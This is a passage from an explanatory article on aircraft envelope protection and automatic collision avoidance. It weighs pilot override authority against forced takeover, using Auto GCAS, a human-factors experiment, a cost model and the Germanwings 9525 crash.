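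In another article, Airbus (2023) reports that the latest generations of airliners, which have envelope protection, have had 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents than older ones. The generations also differ in displays, engines and training, so the limits may explain only part of the reduction. The figure is also not evidence that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected aircraft. Boeing's preference for pilot authority did not help the crews of the 737 MAX, in which MCAS could move the stabilizer further than pilots could counter with the control column.

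### The controls for Auto GCAS

An F-16 pilot can stop an Auto GCAS recovery without letting go of the stick, by pressing a paddle switch on it. The pilot can also put the system in standby, which disables automatic recoveries.

Using the paddle removes protection for one maneuver, but standby can remove it for a whole flight. The risk that the system stays off beyond that flight depends on whether it becomes active again at start-up, as Garmin's ESP does, and on squadron rules about when a pilot may use standby. Lockheed Martin's public description mentions a pilot override but covers neither point.

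Fighter Sweep describes the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a disoriented F-16 pilot request a recovery without waiting for Auto GCAS. It can't help a pilot who wrongly feels that the aircraft is level, so it supplements Auto GCAS but doesn't replace it.

### An experiment on asking first

Many pilots would rather give permission before a machine takes over. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps pilots when the machine asks first. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 Army aviators averaging about 2,600 flight hours did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: turning off warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks.

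When a model estimated that a pilot had too much to do, the computer either suggested automating a task (voluntary activation) or took it over (forced activation). In the forced sessions, the pilot could not refuse or take the task back. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for taking over (a transparent display). In the other half, the researchers hid the panel (an opaque display). Each pilot spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations.

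The researchers measured workload with questionnaires, task scores, heart activity and pupil size. They measured awareness by freezing the screen to ask about the situation and by tracking eye movements. They measured trust with a questionnaire and by how long the aviators looked at tasks the computer was doing.

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
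|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Time looking at the automated fuel job | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

With voluntary activation, the aviators understood the situation and handled the radios better. Their better understanding may come partly from the questions used to measure it, because one was about which jobs the computer had recently done, and someone who has just pressed the switch knows the answer. The aviators also spent less time checking the automated fuel job, which the researchers interpret as trust, although the trust questionnaire showed no difference.

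The conclusions about the display are much weaker. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and that the opaque one helped aviators predict events. But in their own averages, aviators with the transparent display multitasked more efficiently and predicted events far better. The mismatch may have arisen because the researchers combined their measures with a statistical method that does not fix which end of a scale means "more". Until someone resolves it, their advice to use opaque displays by default has little support.

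The sample was small, and a desktop task has none of the motion or danger of flight. The forced sessions also had no override, unlike systems such as Auto GCAS, which the pilot can stop. The researchers would still keep forced takeover for collision avoidance, as long as the pilot gets a clear explanation and can quickly regain control.

### When an override does more harm than good

An override can save an aircraft whose computers have false data, but a startled or disoriented pilot can use it to stop a maneuver the aircraft needs. A disoriented pilot may press the switch just as deliberately as one who has correctly spotted a false alarm.

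The cost test used earlier can weigh the two possibilities. As before, p is the chance that the hazard is real, L is the loss in a collision and C is the cost of an unneeded maneuver. Let u be the chance that the pilot stops an unneeded maneuver in time, and v the chance that the pilot stops a needed one. If needed maneuvers otherwise succeed, an override reduces the expected loss when

(1 − p) C u > p L v

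Suppose 90% of a system's automatic maneuvers are needed, and the human overrides half of the unneeded ones and 1% of the needed ones. If overriding a needed maneuver does 1000 units of harm, the override adds an average of 9 units of harm per maneuver. If an unneeded maneuver does 10 units of harm, as a brief pull-up in empty sky might, the override prevents an average of only 0.5 units and does more harm than good. If an unneeded maneuver does 1000 units, as a false push toward the ground might, the override prevents an average of 50 units and is well worth having.

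Overrides are most valuable on systems that lower the nose, such as stall protection, but an automatic pull-up can also be dangerous. In 1999, Airbus was considering automatic recovery from terrain warnings for the A3XX, which became the A380. Rogers pointed out that aircraft circling in a holding pattern had received false warnings when the radar altimeter picked up another aircraft. An automatic climb there could cause a collision, and he called such a system without an override "unconscionable".

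The calculation also assumes that pilots would use the system with or without an override switch. If they would reject a system without one, including the switch may save more lives overall, even if someone occasionally dies because of it.

### Germanwings 9525

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The copilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had rehearsed the maneuver on the previous flight, according to Fortune (2015).

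Lubitz did not have to override any protection, because the controlled autopilot descent described in the BEA's report stayed within the A320's hard limits. A ground proximity warning was useless because the only person at the controls intended to crash. The captain could not get in through the strengthened cockpit door, which airlines had introduced after September 11 to stop attackers.

Three weeks later, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control agency, suggested considering systems that would let people on the ground take over an aircraft in an emergency. Bloomberg (2015) quotes him as saying that drones had shown the technology existed, but that using it in airliners was "something for the next decade". He wanted a thorough evaluation of the advantages and disadvantages first.

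One disadvantage is that controllers could take over the wrong aircraft. Suppose that one flight in 100 million has a suicidal pilot, and that controllers wrongly suspect the pilot on one in a million of the others. They would then take over about 100 flights with innocent pilots for every one with a suicidal pilot, perhaps including some whose crews were too busy with a fire to answer the radio. Hackers could also target the takeover link, the objection experts had raised to President Bush's similar idea in 2001. US rules also make the captain directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it, which would be hard to defend if somebody on the ground could take the controls away.

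An onboard automatic terrain recovery system would need neither a radio link nor a judgment about the pilot's intentions, because it would respond only to the terrain. NLR reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not have a version of Auto GCAS, but that pilots insist on final authority. A system that pilots could override would not have stopped Lubitz. If they could not override it, designers would also have to keep pilots from interfering with its power supply and data, and an innocent crew could not stop a mistaken maneuver caused by a faulty map. Even then, a determined pilot could crash by shutting down the engines.

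A European task force led by EASA left the door design unchanged and endorsed having two people in the cockpit at all times. In describing its response, EASA emphasizes pilots' medical and psychological fitness.

The British pilots' union, BALPA (2016), opposed a two-person rule because it thought the rule was unlikely to be very effective, and it wanted airlines to deal with security problems before takeoff. It also argued that psychological testing would almost certainly not have prevented the crash. A second person in the cockpit could at least try to open the door for the captain, and the rule would not give a machine or a controller power over every other crew. But that person might be unable to overcome a violent pilot, and would be one more person with access to the controls.

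### How often do pilots switch protection off?

Airbus crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of RAs, and front crash prevention was switched on in 93 percent of inspected cars. These are still the most useful figures, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for Auto GCAS, ESP or airliner stall protection. The surveys of fighter pilots measured trust, not how often the pilots use standby or the paddle.

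Crews can leave a protection on without using all of it, so a record of switch positions could miss some disuse. Airbus advised pilots to respond to a terrain warning by pulling the stick fully back, which the aircraft's hard limits make safe. Rogers found in 1999 that no US airline flying these aircraft had adopted the procedure, because none thought it prudent.

For Auto GCAS, the Air Force could publish the share of flights flown with the system in standby, the number of recoveries that pilots interrupted, and how many of those interrupted recoveries were needed. The last figure would give an estimate of v. Lockheed Martin already analyzes F-16 activations, so much of the evidence may already exist, but the count would have to include pilots who interrupted a recovery and crashed.
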